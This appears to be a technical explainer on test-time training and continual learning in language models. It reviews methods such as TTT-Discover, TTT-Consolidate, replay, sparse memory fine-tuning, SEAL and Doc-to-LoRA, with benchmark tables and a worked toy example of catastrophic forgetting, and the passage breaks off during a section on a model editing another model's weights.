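| Training | Reuse of earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the best attempt | Yes | 1,203 |
| Favours the best attempt, fixed β | Yes | 1,484 |
| For the average | Yes | 1,986 |
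| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Favours the best attempt | No | 5,274 |
| For the average | No | 5,329 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

Most of the improvement comes from reuse, which needs no weight changes. Training without reuse hardly helps. When combined with reuse, training for the average adds little, but training for the best attempt cuts the time by another 42%, enough to beat the human record of 1,371. These results cover one problem, with one run per row, so the exact figures may be partly due to luck. Still, they suggest that changing the weights is useful here only as part of a well-designed search.

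Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, challenge even that. They kept TTT-Discover's search but froze the weights and added two sets of written notes. One records practical lessons, such as why a program crashed, and the other records ideas that raised the score. The model updates both every few steps, then adapts a suitable idea to the solution it is trying to improve.

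Notes gave better results than weight updates on all three inequalities. With gpt-oss-120b, the Erdős bound (lower is better) was 0.380862 with notes, 0.380876 with weight updates, and 0.380945 with neither. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using notes took 83% to 85% less computation. Using both was worse than using notes alone, and on one inequality it was worse than using neither. Notes also gave better results in a second system, ThetaEvolve.

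These results are a serious problem for the claim that discovery requires learning in the weights. But the margins are small, and Liu and colleagues took the training scores from the original papers instead of running both methods side by side. They also tested only mathematical constructions. Training made a much bigger difference to the kernel in TTT-Discover's experiments than to these inequalities in Liu and colleagues' tests, so a kernel would have been a harder test for notes.

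*HarnessTTT* (2026), by contrast, trains one model to write the code that directs another, frozen model. With the same number of attempts, updating the first model's weights gave better results earlier than updating the context or training the model that carries out the work. What the method learned with a frozen model of 9 billion weights also transferred to GPT-5.5, which then matched or exceeded the best reported results on nine of 14 tasks. Similarly, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to guide the much larger GLM-5.2. If training one model to direct another works well, a company could get some of the benefit of test-time training without changing its largest model.

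### TTT-Consolidate

Unlike TTT-Discover, which needs a graded score for each attempt, TTT-Consolidate uses no score while it is working on a problem. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with eight traces from several models, and some or all of these traces reach the wrong answer. People usually combine such traces by taking a vote or by putting all eight in a prompt and asking for a better solution, which the paper calls prompt aggregation.

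TTT-Consolidate trains on the traces instead. In the inner loop, it takes a few gradient steps on one shared LoRA adapter to make the tokens of all eight traces more likely, given the question. It then removes the traces from the context, and the model writes a fresh solution from only the question and an instruction to reason from what it has memorised. The adapter returns to its original weights before the next problem.

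Training on eight wrong solutions could teach the model the wrong answer. The outer loop is meant to prevent this. Before any test, Wu and colleagues run the inner loop on mathematics problems, compare the fresh solution with one written by GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and adjust the adapter's starting weights to improve later solutions. TTT-E2E likewise prepares weights to be updated. The method mostly fails without the outer loop. On AIME 2026, the 1.7-billion-weight model scored 5.0% with the inner loop alone and 26.7% with both loops.

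Wrong traces can contain useful parts. In the counting question, one trace counted both sets of multiples correctly but did not account for the overlap, and another accounted for the overlap but miscounted it. A model that learned from both could reach 47, but voting could not, because neither trace gives that answer.

Wu and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on ten benchmarks. The table shows the scores, in percent, for four of them and the average for all ten. ArXivMath contains research-level mathematics, HMMT is a student competition, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. Extended thinking means giving the model only the question and up to 16,000 tokens to reason. Prompt aggregation had the same token limit.

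| Model | Traces supplied | Method | AIME 2026 | ArXivMath | HMMT, Feb. 2026 | GPQA | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | Extended thinking | 40.8 | 13.9 | 21.9 | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | All wrong | Prompt aggregation | 21.7 | 2.8 | 17.8 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | All wrong | TTT-Consolidate | 26.7 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 22.7 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Minority right | Prompt aggregation | 42.1 | 16.7 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
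| Qwen3-1.7B | Minority right | TTT-Consolidate | 30.0 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 42.9 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | Extended thinking | 68.3 | 16.7 | 40.5 | 51.5 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | All wrong | Prompt aggregation | 36.7 | 5.6 | 24.6 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | All wrong | TTT-Consolidate | 39.1 | 37.9 | 48.5 | 22.5 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Minority right | Prompt aggregation | 61.7 | 23.6 | 26.1 | 30.8 | 35.0 |
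| Qwen3-4B | Minority right | TTT-Consolidate | 47.6 | 42.9 | 57.7 | 64.6 | 57.6 |

TTT-Consolidate makes better use of bad traces than prompt aggregation does. But when all eight traces are wrong, both models do better on average if they ignore the traces and think for longer, and the 4B model did so on seven of the ten benchmarks. Extended thinking also did better than TTT-Consolidate on AIME 2026 and on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, in every setting, even when some traces were right. On AIME 2026, prompt aggregation also beat TTT-Consolidate when some traces were right.

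When only a minority of the traces are right, TTT-Consolidate beats extended thinking on average, by 7 points for the smaller model and 11 for the larger. This comparison is less fair than it looks, because TTT-Consolidate sometimes received a correct solution that none of the source models had found, while extended thinking received only the question. For questions that none of 40 sampled traces had solved, Wu and colleagues gave frontier models the answer and had them correct some of the traces.

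Other tests do show that the method combines the traces instead of counting answers. When the researchers trained a separate adapter on each trace and took a vote among the eight resulting solutions, the average score was 11.7%, compared with 22.0% for one adapter trained on all eight. They also took groups where most traces were right and swapped the final answers, so that most were now wrong, but left the reasoning unchanged. TTT-Consolidate lost 5 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. A version of aggregation trained with reinforcement learning lost up to 64 points, so it had apparently relied on the final answers.

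### When updates beat more thinking at equal compute

TTT-Consolidate looks good in its own equal-compute tests. With the 1.7B model, it scored 35.4% on groups of traces that were mostly wrong, while voting over 18 traces scored 22.6% and used 50% more computation. But the researchers chose these groups because most of the traces were wrong, which is when voting should do badly.

The more natural alternative is to spend all the compute on extended thinking. Each trace took about 9 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, which is roughly what the 1.7B model needs to think for 16,000 tokens. The whole procedure took about 10¹⁵, enough for roughly a dozen runs of extended thinking. A single run averages 28.5%, and a vote among a dozen would probably do better. The case for consolidation is much stronger if the traces already exist, because the 1.7B model then took only 25 seconds to train and answer,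 compared with 55 seconds for prompt aggregation with thinking.

Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, found a case where updating the weights made performance worse. After some training on similar tasks, gpt-oss-120b had a fixed number of attempts at writing GPU kernels faster than a reference version. With 64 independent attempts per task, it succeeded on 18 of 20 tasks. On a subset of five tasks, a single attempt succeeded 53.3% of the time, but after one to five gradient steps, the success rate at the best stage of training was only 30.6%. The updates had concentrated the model on mediocre solutions that happened to work early, and it stopped producing the unusual ones that were fastest.

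This conflicts less with TTT-Discover's results than it might seem to. Barnes used GRPO, which trains for the average reward, ran only a few steps on five tasks at once, and did not have the model build on earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that such training achieves very little. Barnes's goal was also easier. The model could already beat a reference kernel in a few tries, whereas beating the best human kernel took thousands of attempts that built on one another.

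Updating the weights has a clearer advantage on long documents, because irrelevant tokens dilute attention. If the number of irrelevant tokens in the earlier example grew from 100 to 100,000, the useful token would need a lead of about 12 points instead of 5 to keep its share of attention. Longer reasoning doesn't fix this, because the model searches the document with the same weights for each new token and has the same trouble finding the right passage.

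*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that changes how the model searches a document. The model reads the document once and stores its keys and values. A few gradient steps on short random passages then update only the weights that produce the queries. Updating all the weights would take much more computation, since a single step on a document of 100,000 tokens takes as much as generating about 120,000 tokens. With equal computation, the query updates outperformed extra thinking on long-document tasks for Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights. For the 4B model, the method improved average scores on two collections of such tasks by 12.6 and 14.1 points.

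So updating the weights seems most worthwhile when the current weights limit what more thinking can achieve. The model may be unable to find the relevant passage, or it may keep proposing solutions of the same quality when a graded score could lead it to better ones. When the model already solves the problem in some attempts, more attempts and a good checker are usually a better use of compute.

The evidence for two of these methods also comes from small models, and scale may help or hurt them. When the model went from 1.7 to 4 billion weights, TTT-Consolidate's lead over prompt aggregation grew, but its deficit against extended thinking when all traces were wrong also grew slightly. TTT-Discover used a larger model, though one well behind the best of late 2026. It also works only where scores are graded, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues name problems with all-or-nothing rewards, or no reliable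 reward, as the most important next step. Most office work, such as replying to an angry customer, has no reliable reward.

All these updates are also temporary. TTT-Discover keeps the kernel and discards the weights that produced it, which may by then be worse at everything else. Some of what it discards could be valuable. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem improved a model's results on others. Keeping such gains would require persistent updates.

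### What frozen models proved in 2026

During the same period, general-purpose models made much larger advances in mathematics, apparently without these methods. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem. This problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI used a general reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem.

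The prompts became simpler over the year. OpenAI's first attempt at First Proof, a set of ten research questions with unpublished answers, involved a "chaotic sprint" with human help. By July, the company believed a simple prompting strategy was enough, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt behind one successful proof was there to make the model put in enough effort.

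OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra solved ten open problems in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total at an existing model's prices, or about $200 per problem. That is less than half the cost of one TTT-Discover run. Willison (2026) reads the $2,000 as the cost of each problem, and notes that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

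OpenAI's much larger release on 6 October 2026 gives some idea. Retraction Watch reported that month, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, that the manuscripts were by an unreleased model and contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. The three withdrawn papers shared a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

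OpenAI describes prompts and token costs but doesn't mention training on each problem, so the model's weights were probably frozen while it worked. Reinforcement learning before release had presumably taught the model much of how to reason, but it could solve a particular problem without training on its failed attempts. A model with frozen weights can evidently do original research at a very high level, at least in a field where a computer can check the result.

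This doesn't show that updates are useless. A stronger model with frozen weights can beat a weaker one that learns, and both might gain from learning. The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no reported progress would be a good test of whether updates help. TTT-Discover could not be applied to them directly, however, because a proof is usually either right or wrong, and a model that has only failed has no best attempt to learn from. Training on easier variants of a problem, as AlphaProof does, is one way around this, if someone can generate good variants of research problems.

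## Keeping what was learned without losing older abilities

TTT-Discover and TTT-Consolidate discard their weight changes after each problem. A system that keeps its changes has to train the same weights that store everything it learned before, and new training can quickly destroy old abilities. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that people naturally learn step by step from a changing stream of experience, but that this is very difficult for artificial neural networks.

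### Two tasks and one shared weight

A toy model predicts how many days a payment takes to clear. It adds two weights, one for every payment and one for the type of payment, domestic or foreign. All the weights start at zero. In training on domestic payments, which take 4 days, gradient descent moves the shared and domestic weights equally, so both end at 2.

The developer then trains the model only on foreign payments, which take 10 days. The model predicts 2 + 0 = 2, and training again splits the correction equally. The shared weight rises to 6 and the foreign weight to 4, which gives the right answer of 10. But the prediction for a domestic payment is now 6 + 2 = 8 days, twice what it should be.

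The model could have gotten both answers right with a shared weight of 2, a domestic weight of 2 and a foreign weight of 8. Gradient descent did not find this solution because the loss on foreign payments contains no information about domestic ones.

The developer could protect the old answer by freezing the shared weight, so that only the foreign weight changes. But if a new banking system later makes every payment two days faster, one change to the shared weight would correct both predictions, while a model with that weight frozen would have to learn the change separately for each. Researchers call this tradeoff between keeping old abilities (stability) and being able to learn from new data (plasticity) the stability–plasticity dilemma.

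Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the forgetting problem in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two, and it soon lost the sums it had learned first.

### Forgetting in current language models

Much larger networks still have this problem. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next. The test questions required the model to use the facts as well as repeat them, for example by working out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

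The final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts when the training data for each fact was one sentence in two formats. It correctly answered 46% when the data for each fact was 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences.

How the researchers taught the model a fact had little effect on whether it retained that fact after further training. They taught it one fact and then ten more, varying the teaching method separately at each stage. The model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact when the later facts were taught as repeated sentences, and 44% to 48% when they were taught through varied examples. So a company could carefully train a filing rule into its assistant and still lose it if a later update taught new facts as repeated sentences.

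Some of the forgotten information was still in the weights. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact but still gave the sentence stating it a higher probability than before learning the fact. The median case kept 69% of the original increase in log-probability. About two-thirds of the model's answers in these cases gave the newest fact instead. The model may partly be losing access to the older facts, though O'Neill and colleagues don't show that those facts can be recovered.

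These figures may not apply to ordinary knowledge, because most of the invented facts contradicted what the model had already learned. The varied examples also changed the weights less overall, which may explain part of their advantage.

Training harder on each fact can damage a model's other abilities. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) found that a single gradient step on a new fact taught the model nothing measurable. But after a session that trained Qwen3-4B on 30 facts, with 20 passes over each, one measure of its older abilities fell from 0.865 to 0.485 and another from 0.86 to 0.72.

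Larger models don't necessarily forget less. *ChainLoRA* (2026) trained models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights on four text-classification tasks in turn, using a method meant to limit forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell by 2.0, 3.2 and 1.6 percentage points respectively. Losses on a set of questions from Yahoo could be much larger, especially for the largest model.

### Losing the ability to learn

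A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In the payment example, forgetting means getting domestic payments wrong after learning about foreign ones. Loss of plasticity would mean that, after years of updates, the model needs far more examples to learn about a third type.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured how continued training affects a transformer's ability to learn. Their models had 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly it learned. They then discarded the copy so that Vietnamese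 would still be new to the model in the next test.

At first, experience with other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model got worse at it, and the larger ones took longer to reach that point. Three small models that trained on all eight languages mixed together also declined, so sudden changes of task can't be the whole cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

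$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.8269}$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ is the number of blocks of 5 billion tokens. For a billion weights, this gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. That fits an earlier study's finding that models of this size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone can't prevent the problem, because the delay grows more slowly than the model. But scale could still postpone the problem for a very long time. For a model with a trillion weights, their formula gives a delay of about 540 trillion tokens. This estimate is rough because the largest model they tested was about 3,000 times smaller.

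### Continual backpropagation

One suspected cause is that some of a network's units stop contributing. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) reports that this may happen to up to 90% of a network's units over long training. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and colleagues at the University of Alberta developed continual backpropagation, a variant of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients. Ordinary training gives units random weights only once, at the start, while continual backpropagation keeps giving new random weights to units that have become useless.

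The method keeps a running score of how useful each unit is. For unit $i$, with output $h_i$ and outgoing weights $v_{ik}$, the update is

$$u_i \leftarrow d\,u_i + (1-d)\,|h_i| \sum_k |v_{ik}|$$

where $d$ is a constant slightly below 1. A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or if the next layer gives that output little weight. *Class-Incremental Learning for Honey Botanical Origin Classification with Hyperspectral Images* (2025), which applies the method to identifying honey, describes the remaining steps. At intervals, the algorithm replaces a small fraction of the lowest-scoring units in each layer. It sets the new units' outgoing weights to zero, so they don't disturb what the network already does. A new unit therefore starts with a score of zero, and the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates, for example 2,000, to give it time to become useful.

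This method lets networks learn for much longer, and Amii reports that they sometimes seem able to continue indefinitely. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) found that the method kept the share of inactive units nearly flat over 400 million steps of reinforcement learning, while the share rose steadily under standard training.

The evidence is weaker for language models. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But their model with 12 million weights lost the most plasticity, and its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. The researchers suggest continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but didn't test it. Resetting inactive units probably wouldn't fix the whole problem.

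### Replaying old data

The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to keep some old training data and mix it with the new. If the developer in the payment example trained on both types together after the domestic stage, the shared weight would settle at about 4.67, the domestic weight at −0.67 and the foreign weight at 5.33. These weights correctly give 4 days for domestic and 10 days for foreign.

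Developers already use replay widely. For example, the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a Japanese model built by continuing to train Llama 2 on a mixture of Japanese and English text. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model learned six sets of facts in sequence. Without replay, it retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set after five later updates, compared with 84.8% with replay.

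However, such retention figures exclude facts the model never learned. The model recalled 61.2% of the 3,000 facts when trained on all of them at once, but only 31.0%, about half as many, when it learned them in sequence with replay. Under *In-Cell Learning*'s full procedure, the model retained at least 84.9% of what it had first learned from each set, so the low total is probably due more to poor learning at each step than to forgetting.

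Replay also takes storage and computation. If half of each batch is old data, training on the same amount of new data takes about twice as long. A company that adapts an open model usually doesn't have the model's original training data, and a provider may not be allowed to keep customers' documents for later use. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton, Dohare and colleagues call replay an acknowledgement that deep learning doesn't work for continual learning. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but replay still seems to be one of the most dependable methods in practice.

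### Changing fewer weights

A LoRA adapter limits what an update can change by leaving the original weights fixed, which is the equivalent of freezing the shared weight. An adapter takes about as much storage as one short iPhone video, according to Transformer, which also notes that adapters suit small updates better than large new skills.

Sparse memory fine-tuning is more selective. The developer adds a large table of memory entries to the model, and each training step changes only the few entries that the current batch uses most. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) found that this taught new facts with much less forgetting than LoRA or full fine-tuning. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method on a model with half a billion weights in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. The method raised the score on medical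 exam questions by 2.5 points, less than LoRA or full fine-tuning did. But it left two measures of older abilities within about a point of where they started, while the other two methods clearly damaged those abilities.

Keeping updates separate doesn't always help either. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged each new adapter from acting on the same directions in the network's inputs as earlier adapters. The overlap fell by more than half, but accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7%, compared with 44.4% without the penalty.

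### Training on the model's own answers

A developer who wants a model to answer complaints in a firm's house style could train it on an employee's replies. If the model rarely produces such wording, training has to change its probabilities a lot, which can disturb unrelated abilities. On-policy training uses text that the model generates itself, so it usually requires smaller changes.

Reinforcement learning is on-policy but needs a reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use an example instead of a reward. One copy of the model acts as the teacher and has both the complaint and the employee's reply in its context window. Another copy, the student, sees only the complaint and writes its own reply. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's. They report that a single model learned several skills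 in sequence this way without getting worse at earlier ones.

The method takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning because the model has to generate new answers throughout training. It also works only if the teacher can learn well from the example in its context.

Results for a related method, SDPO, conflict. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on programming problems and found that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that SDPO forgot more than GRPO in continual training and could even collapse. One reason is that the teacher and student can form a loop that amplifies their errors. This danger is greater over a long series of updates, because each flawed student can become the next teacher.

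O'Neill and colleagues' results also suggest that on-policy training isn't enough on its own. After training on 20 facts, two on-policy methods retained 27% and 31% accuracy, compared with 13% for training on answers the teacher had written in advance and 46% for ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples.

### Sleep phases

A model could also move recent context into its weights during a "sleep" phase, when nobody is using it. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) does this with Hope, the design with memories that change at several speeds. During sleep, the model trains on its own output to turn recent context into longer-lasting knowledge.

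*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) describes a model that makes several passes over its context to refine a set of fast weights, then deletes the text. More passes improved its reasoning about material it could no longer read. The experiments used synthetic tasks, a mathematics benchmark and fairly small models.

The main drawback is the extra computation, since better consolidation takes longer sleep. Sleep also delays learning. If a user corrects an assistant at noon, the correction has to stay in the context window until the next sleep phase. Once the context is gone, the model can't look up a detail that it failed to store.

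### SEAL: a model that writes its own training notes

These methods don't specify what the training data for an update should look like. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) train a model to write that data. Their system, SEAL, rewrites new material and then trains on the result, like a student who turns a textbook chapter into notes and studies them.

Suppose the model receives a passage saying that a firm files invoices by date of payment. It writes a list of implications, for example that an invoice received in February and paid in March belongs in the March folder. Zweiger and colleagues call this list a self-edit. The system trains a LoRA adapter on the text, then asks the updated model questions about the passage without including it in the context. The score measures how useful the self-edit was.

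An outer loop uses these scores to train the model to write better self-edits. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the system tests each one in three training runs. The system then fine-tunes the model on the best self-edit for each passage, which makes the model more likely to write similar ones. This method is much simpler than GRPO, which Zweiger and colleagues found unstable for this purpose.

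The experiment ran for two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its prompt, after training on one passage or on 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
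| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, which fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that repeating a statement teaches a model little it can use. SEAL's notes were slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. But Zweiger and colleagues matched this without reinforcement learning by asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways instead of listing implications, which gave 49.4% accuracy. Two rounds of SEAL then raised accuracy to 55.6%, so the outer loop still helped.

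Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on ARC puzzles, where a self-edit specifies how to vary the examples and how long to train on them. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of 40 self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test was easy in one respect, because they had chosen eight puzzles that were solvable with good settings, and settings picked by people solved all of them.

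The SEAL paper tested forgetting by updating a model on eight passages in a row and testing it on all the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. SEAL's reward measures only how well the model learns the new passage, so it doesn't penalize forgetting. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) includes forgetting in the reward calculation and trains a model to choose which of its layers to update for each new text.

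SEAL also takes a lot of compute to train. Scoring one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to fine-tune and test a model, and each round of 750 runs took about six hours on two H100 chips. The outer loop needs questions with known answers, which a firm's documents rarely include. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions. They also propose that a reasoning model could update its weights partway through a problem, or afterwards to keep what it worked out, but they didn't test this.

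### Doc-to-LoRA: an adapter in one pass

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), from the company Sakana AI, describes a way to adapt a model to a new document without taking gradient steps when the document arrives. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces another network's weights, reads the document and outputs a LoRA adapter for the model. The hypernetwork has 309 million weights, and the model it adapts, Gemma 2, has about 2 billion.

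Before use, the hypernetwork trains on about 3.2 million texts with questions about them. The base model answers each question with the text $c$ in its context. The hypernetwork then has to produce an adapter $H(c)$ that gives the model the same answers without the text, by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(y \mid x, c)\;\big\|\;p_{w+H(c)}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match. Developers can also train an adapter on this objective separately for each document, a technique called context distillation. Charakorn and colleagues pay most of that cost in advance, so that each new document takes one pass through the hypernetwork.

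The table compares the two approaches on three sets of questions about long documents. A score of 1 means doing as well as the base model with the document, shortened if necessary, in its context. The last row shows an ideal case in which context distillation trains on the test question itself.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | MultiFieldQA | QASPER | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.857 | 0.481 | 0.534 | about 0.2 seconds |
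| Context distillation, 25 generated questions | 0.745 | 0.528 | 0.480 | about 7 to 8 minutes |
| Context distillation, test question | 0.901 | 1.041 | 0.945 | about 40 seconds |

Doc-to-LoRA is roughly 2,000 times faster than ordinary context distillation and about as accurate overall, but on two of the three sets it retained only about half of the base model's performance. It did better on short passages, reaching about 82% on one standard test.

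The hypernetwork had trained only on texts of up to 256 tokens, but its adapters let the model retrieve one planted number nearly perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. For a 128,000-token text, the adapted model needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory to answer, compared with over 12 gigabytes for reading the text directly.

The adapter can also damage the model's existing knowledge. Charakorn and colleagues produced adapters from a book chapter and asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to it. The model scored 0.126, compared with 0.175 when it had the chapter in its context. With an adapter made from the sentence "You are a useful assistant", it scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when it had the sentence in its context. They suggest that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because every question in its training was.

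Removing the adapter restores the original model, so the damage is reversible. But this also means Doc-to-LoRA hasn't solved the problem of accumulating knowledge. An assistant with a thousand documents would need to choose which adapters to load or combine many of them, which could worsen the interference.

Researchers have since applied the approach to much larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) produces adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With an adapter and no document in its context, the model ranked the correct next token of an unseen document first 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This measures how well the model can reproduce a text, and the developers have not yet tested the adapters on real tasks.

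### Thousands of updates in a row

The longest sequences of updates come from research on editing individual facts directly in the weights. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in 100 batches. Its method preserved the model's language, knowledge, mathematics and coding abilities better than several other methods, most of which did increasing damage as the edits accumulated. Another method, AlphaEdit, did well at first but then declined more noticeably.

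Earlier work had gone further. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports 20,000 edits with almost no change in general abilities. *MEMOIR* (2025) gives the clearest figures for what a model loses as edits accumulate. After 7,000 edits, its model gave the new answer to 92% of the edited questions and 85% of reworded versions. After 15,000 edits, these figures were 87% and 78%. Its score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged fell only from 99% to 98%. AlphaEdit scored 2% or less on all three measures at both points.

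These numbers are much larger than O'Neill and colleagues' 20 facts, but the tests are easier. Editing benchmarks mostly check whether a model can repeat a fact or recognise it in other words. They rarely test whether it can combine the fact with other knowledge, and they don't involve learning a skill. So 10,000 successful edits to facts are only weak evidence that an assistant could learn how a firm handles disputed invoices.

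### Oak Lab, Engram and the claim that forgetting is curable

Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview with them, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The founders argue that agents should keep learning because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximate picture of it needs constant updating. They want to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

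Some evidence is encouraging. Forgetting doesn't always mean that a network has run out of room, as the payment example shows, and language models can retain traces of facts they no longer use. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that large pretrained robot models forgot little when they learned tasks one after another through reinforcement learning, even without special protection against forgetting. The paper attributes this partly to the models' size, since a network with very many weights can change in many ways without affecting what it already knows.

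But most of this evidence comes from methods other than Sutton's. Continual backpropagation was designed to keep networks able to learn, not to preserve what they learned. Replacing only the least useful units should do little harm to old knowledge, but the gradient steps between replacements can still overwrite the useful ones. In the payment example, all the weights are in use, so the method would have nothing to replace and the model would still forget. Forgetting looks treatable at language-model scale, but the evidence is far from showing that it can be "totally" solved.

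Engram, another new company, plans to give each team its own model instead of building one that learns everything. One founder, Dan Biderman, was first author on *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, and the other, Jessy Lin, on the original paper on sparse memory fine-tuning. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they describe training adapters on a team's documents and its conversations with AI agents, with methods including reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. Engram is working with Notion, Microsoft and the legal AI company Harvey.

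Separate models avoid the conflict that arises when one firm files by payment date and another by supplier. They could also be cheaper to use. Biderman says that a trained model can sometimes answer in 100 tokens what would take a leading model 100,000, because it doesn't have to search and reread the team's files. This is the company's own figure, and it leaves out the cost of training. Engram needs access to a model's weights, so open models are the easiest for it to use.

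A team's adapter still has to absorb years of changes, so Engram faces the same forgetting problem on a smaller scale. But it doesn't have to train all of that knowledge into the weights. Biderman expects the model to keep using tools and stored documents, and says the hard part is deciding what to train in and what to leave outside.

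## Models that edit weights by reasoning about them

SEAL writes its own training notes, but gradient descent still turns those notes into weight changes. In November 2026, several groups described a method without gradients, in which a language model inspects a network's weights, reasons about which ones cause a fault, and writes new values in code.

### GPT-6 Astra edits a small model

Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and three co-authors described the method on 2 November in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open reasoning model that tends to repeat itself until it reaches its token limit. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that 93% of the small model's answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

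Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on for each token. A direction is a particular pattern across such a list. Fan and colleagues, who later used edits of the same kind, write the change to a matrix $W$ as

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

where $u$ is the direction, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ is the share of it to remove. If the matrix would have written (3, 4) into the hidden state, $u$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the edited matrix writes (1.5, 4).

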